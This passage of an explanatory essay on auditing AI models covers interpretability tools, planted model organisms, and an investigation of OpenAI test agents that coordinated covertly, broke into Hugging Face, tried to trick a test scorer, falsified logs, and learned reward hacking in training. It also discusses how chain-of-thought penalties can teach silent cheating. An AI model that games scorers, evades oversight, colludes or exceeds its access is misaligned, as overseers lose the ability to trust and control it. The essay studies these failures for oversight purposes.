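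The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always picks the more probable answer. *W* can therefore help only by changing the probability of a "yes", and the average gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average change in that probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then bounds that average change in terms of the amount of information in *W*.

Suppose the earlier evidence leaves the chance of a "yes" at 50%, and the tool moves it to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The best predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool provides about 0.020 natural units of information, so the theorem limits the gain in accuracy to √(½ × 0.020) ≈ 0.10, almost exactly the gain here.

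If a model states its whole rule truthfully, *V* and *X* already determine *Y*, and no internal tool can add anything. An experiment with such a model could make a good tool look useless, or make a tool look valuable for uncovering something the auditor could have learned by asking.

The theorem describes an ideal predictor, but a real one can do worse when it has more evidence, as the investigator in AuditBench did with honesty steering.

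### What the tools added in practice

The language model GPT-5.1 received the ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, then proposed a rule to explain how the audited model made those decisions. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. The figures below give the percentage of those cases in which GPT-4.1's answer matched the audited model's.

| Evidence added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
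|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, reading the explanation worked better than any tool that examined its internals. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy. A false explanation lowered accuracy by about two points compared with no explanation.

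The gradient methods were better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the complete rule. For models without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4% on a combined measure of how many relevant fields the auditor found and how many of its choices were correct, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone. The auditor still had to work out thresholds, such as the price above which a model would refuse. For rules that used four fields, every method predicted only about 57% to 61% of decisions. Such a rule has 16 branches, so ten cases cannot cover them all.

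Zhong and colleagues examined why the tools differed. For relevance patching, most of the explainable variation in a field's score depended on whether the rule used that field. For the logit lens and most of the autoencoder variants, the variation depended much more on which field was being scored. The autoencoder labels described details of the car whether or not those details affected the decision. In one variant, they mentioned condition an average of 123 times when the rule used it and 110 times when it did not.

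The successful tools were forms of feature attribution, an older kind of explanation that had worked badly for engineers in the experiments with X-rays and watermarks. It was well suited to the conditions here because the inputs came in ten named fields, and the cause of every decision was among them.

Zhong and colleagues also set an AI coding agent to look for a better method. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, but gained only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new kind of internal evidence that helped. They regard their test as easier than a real audit, since the models were small and their rules simple. But a real auditor can choose what to ask next, and so might need internal tools less or make better use of their hints.

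### Behaviour that nobody planted

It is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour would also work on behaviour a model picked up by itself. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on odd behaviour that turned up when models answered prompts, most of which came from real conversations.

In one example, a programmer's script contained a function called randomNum, which took two numbers named max and min. In 26 of 30 answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code would return a number from 2 to 11. The misleading names had evidently caused the mistake, because it appeared in only one of 30 answers after an AI investigator renamed the two numbers a and b, which didn't change how the code worked.

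The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was no more than 15 points. Opus 4.8 either saw only the conversation or could also use activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in ordinary sentences.

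None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model under study. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The tools changed some answers, but made them worse about as often as better. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

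Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to detect because it often leaves something out of place. If researchers have trained a model to keep a particular word secret, a tool may show that word in the model's internal activity even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. But when a model misreads a function because of the names max and min, those names are already in the prompt, so finding them in the model's activity doesn't show that they caused the mistake.

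Their result covers only some kinds of internal evidence. All three tools read the model's activity at particular points, and the researchers did not test methods based on gradients. They also barred the predictor from changing the activity and observing the effect, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. A real auditor could make such changes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California.

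The same study is also relevant to whether auditors could rely on a model to report on itself. Training models on these experiments made them much better at predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. But a second model trained on the same information about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The models showed no sign of using knowledge about themselves that an outsider lacked.

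### How the planting affects the result

Researchers call models with planted faults "model organisms", by analogy with the laboratory animals that biologists study. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the way researchers plant a fault affects what auditing tools later reveal.

Their October 2026 study used versions of Llama 3.1 8B with one of three medical biases. One favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third gave Asian patients low doses. The researchers trained each model only to choose the biased answer and did not train its written reasoning. An AI auditor then examined 163 of these models three times each, starting from ten of the model's biased answers.

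The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Without internal tools, the auditor tended to be more successful when a model's written reasoning more often mentioned the patient characteristic behind its answer (a correlation of 0.79).

Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the car-buying models from Pando with the same hidden rules but a different training method. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities. Their chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma model's, and their written reasoning scored less than half as well on a test of how natural it looked. The damage probably also explains why they failed to continue after "yes, because", since they had learned to answer with a single word.

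Retraining repaired much of the damage. The logit lens also tended to become more useful in the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor performance in Pando may be partly due to how the researchers trained the models. But models that recovered more were not always easier to audit. An internal tool detected less sign of bias in the gender-biased models that kept more of their chat quality, and more in the racially biased models that had better medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues found only correlations and cannot tell which features of the training caused these differences.

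### A planted rule is not a learned objective

In all of these games, researchers chose a behaviour and trained a model until it displayed that behaviour. They designed the training so that the model learned what they rewarded, unlike in CoinRun. An auditor who uncovers a planted preference for Russia's interests could help catch a dishonest developer or a saboteur, but this success is only indirect evidence that the auditor could find an objective that arose by accident.

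Planted faults could make the games easier than real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The games could also be harder than real audits, since a model may conceal an accidental fault less firmly than one it was trained to hide. Researchers can't check which is true because nobody has a collection of models whose accidental objectives are known.

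Pando's rules are even less like a learned objective. In "Buy the car if it is used", one labelled field alone determines every decision, whereas no explanation of a single jump could have revealed the CoinRun agent's goal.

Most of the unplanted behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied were reactions to particular words in a prompt. The models were not hiding these behaviours, and few of them looked like the pursuit of a goal. None of these experiments tested whether an auditor can find an objective that a model acquired by accident and conceals.

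### Internal evidence in a system card

Developers already use internal evidence to assess models when there is no known answer to check their findings against. They publish some of this evidence in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. It reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

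Anthropic could learn that the actions happened without looking inside the model. The internal evidence bears on whether the model took them by mistake or despite having some internal representation of the rule. This difference could affect the remedy, because clearer instructions might prevent a mistake but would help less if the model already represents the rule and breaks it anyway.

The experiments are a reason to be careful with this kind of claim. In Pando, autoencoder labels often described what was in the input, whether or not it influenced the decision. Activity related to rule-breaking might likewise appear in a model because the conversation mentions a prohibition. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use internal tools on questions whose true answers nobody knows, and that most of the examples include warnings about how far to trust the tools.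 Yoo's language-model auditor gave such warnings much less often when it cited internal evidence in policy reports.

Anthropic bases its overall judgement on more than internal evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The *Risk Report* argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour and alignment. The report's stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

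In its 1 September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports increased uncertainty after events outside the alignment audits, namely disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

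## Investigators reading AI agents' reasoning after an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. Outside investigators had to work out what the agents had been trying to achieve, mainly from their chains of thought and the messages they had sent one another. Nobody had a known answer to check the investigators' conclusions against, as researchers did in the auditing games, where they had planted the behaviour.

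### The attack and the first explanation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a program through a specified, known flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was the main driver.

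Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. This initially seemed to explain the break-in, but the investigators who read the agents' reasoning came to a different conclusion.

### What the investigators could read

The investigators came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

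The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and full chain of thought.

The investigators did not have all these transcripts at first. They started with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents that had written only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

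For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The set contained every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the main board, found by a simple text search. With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. They could make this check only because the board was a separate record. From the transcripts alone, they could not have told how much was missing.

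Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. It went through all of them twelve times, each time looking for a different behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages, along with some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators themselves checked as many passages as they could.

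### Why the scorer mattered more than the answers

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand ExploitGym's scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. The researchers based this on what the agents already had and believed.

Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the specified flaw could not get them into the target program. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking in. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way.

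An agent with this mistaken belief had little use for an answer key, because it already had the flag. It needed a way to make the flag look honestly earned. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. By 10 July, the day before they broke in, most messages on the board were about how to trick the scorer.

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, allowing several motives per agent.

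| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two motives, so these counts can't show which mattered more. When the model had to label each agent with one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. They had no time to check the labels in detail.

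One agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack hoped to find other agents' logs and reasoned that "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." It could have been looking for a solution, a clue about the scorer or anything useful. This ambiguity makes the tally weaker evidence than the argument that the agents already had the flag and thought it would not be enough.

### What they could not check

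Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident about this attack than about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

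The model that produced the analysis had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in it, but were not confident they would have detected any. In Yoo's earlier experiment, a language-model auditor cited evidence from the wrong case even though it had no connection with the model it was studying.

The transcripts were not completely reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained command results that an agent had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators and OpenAI may be referring to different logs.

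The most serious gap was that the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. With access, they could have given some agents a full description of the scorer and others a set of solutions. If the agents were after the scorer, the description should have made them lose interest in Hugging Face, but the solutions should not have. Without such an experiment, the investigators could not test what the agents were after, just as someone watching the CoinRun agent could not test whether it was after the coin without moving the coin.

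OpenAI had also limited what the investigators could ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's earlier proposal that such investigations establish which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning, but not how it arose from training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

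Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised these limits. One argued that the report was not independent at all, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

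### OpenAI's account of the same agents

OpenAI published its report on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation's report. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It classed this as reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend. Both accounts describe cheating to pass a test, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions more carefully would stop an agent that lacked them, but not one that already had the flag and cheated in case the scorer rejected it.

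Unlike the outside investigators, OpenAI could also study training. It reviewed old chains of thought and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

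Some of OpenAI's evidence does not depend on what the agents wrote about themselves. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, but it doesn't show whether they were looking for solutions or for the scorer's rules.

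The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Readers therefore have little evidence for checking OpenAI's view of the motive. Wijk and colleagues do quote the agents, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim extracts. Their private report had used more than 100, and they had to paraphrase others in the public version.

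### One record for several readers

An agent's chain of thought is a single text, but its possible readers see different amounts of it.

| Reader | What they see | What they can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| User | A summary, if the product offers one | Following how the model approached a request |
| Developer's monitors | The full text | Detecting misbehaviour and stopping a run |
| Outside investigators | The full text of the transcripts they receive | Explaining an incident |
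| Public | Published extracts and paraphrases | Judging the investigators' conclusions |

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning and withheld the raw text, partly to protect its competitive advantage. A summary may be enough for someone checking whether the model understood a question, but a user who suspects that it leaves something out can't compare it with the raw text.

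OpenAI's own staff and monitoring programs can read the agents' full reasoning, but this helps only if they read it in time. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an earlier message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, an alert about unusual account activity exposed the later activity. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning afterwards and now plans to monitor chains of thought more widely.

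For outside investigators, an AI agent's chain of thought is similar to the log of reasons a robot would keep under the IEEE draft, but the chain of thought may not match how the model reached its decision.

### Evidence of a motive, but not proof

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often a chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

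An agent's failure to mention a motive in its reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't have that motive. In the tally, 21 of 100 agents mentioned a wish to help other agents. If agents mentioned this motive only a quarter of the times they acted on it, that count would be consistent with 84 agents having done so. The real rate for these agents is unknown, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from days of hacking. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it would struggle to carry out a long plan that way.

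A motive stated in an agent's reasoning may not have caused its behaviour. Pando's misleading models gave confident reasons unrelated to their decisions, though researchers had trained them to do so. The Hugging Face investigators had better grounds for believing the reasoning they read, because it fitted the agents' messages and actions. Agents asked each other for information about the scorer, and some set up programs to report how it ran after they had submitted their work. A search for agents that manipulated their own chains of thought to fool the scorer found none.

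Even if an agent described this motive faithfully, investigators would not know what objective it had learned in training. An agent might study the scorer because training had taught it to seek a high score for itself. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One told itself, "We should obey collective." Their training might have taught them to help other agents, or to follow any instruction that looked like part of their work. Many of them thought they had already ruined their own chances, so they may have had little to lose.

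OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool. Several objectives could have produced the same behaviour in training. To tell them apart, someone would have to test the model when helping the group clearly meant giving up a good score, and then repeat the test with different kinds of instruction.

The agents' reasoning was much more often about getting past automated checks than about hiding from people, but this finding also came from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of it.

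### Keeping the reasoning useful

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor. It also said that the automated graders in reinforcement learning do not receive the chain of thought.

The second statement matters because training favours whatever the grader rewards. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for passing a task and takes off 0.5 if the reasoning admits to cheating:

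reward = task score − penalty for admitting to cheating

If a grader penalises cheating that appears in a model's reasoning, an honest failure on an impossible task might earn 0, open cheating 0.5 and silent cheating 1. Training would then push the model towards silent cheating. If the grader sees only the result, both kinds of cheating earn 1, so leaving the cheating out of the reasoning brings no extra reward. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model's thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it.

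The attack offers some indirect support for not showing graders the agents' reasoning. Agents that expected the scorer to examine their actions seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, although the agents could also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

This policy removes one reason for a model to disguise its reasoning, but it does not ensure that the text stays readable. The investigators found many extracts hard to understand without a lot of context, and they marked parts of their paraphrases as guesses. One LessWrong commenter suggested a separate phase of training that rewards only legible reasoning. The commenter argued that, because this phase would not also reward passing the task, the model would have no reason to hide how it had passed.

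The policy does not discourage cheating either. The agent that copied the software library received its reward for the result, and a grader without access to the reasoning will reward such a copy unless the result shows signs of copying. Someone else has to read the reasoning, find the loophole and fix the task. OpenAI says it has closed the vast majority of the loopholes it has observed, but its review after the attack found new ones that models had already learned to use.
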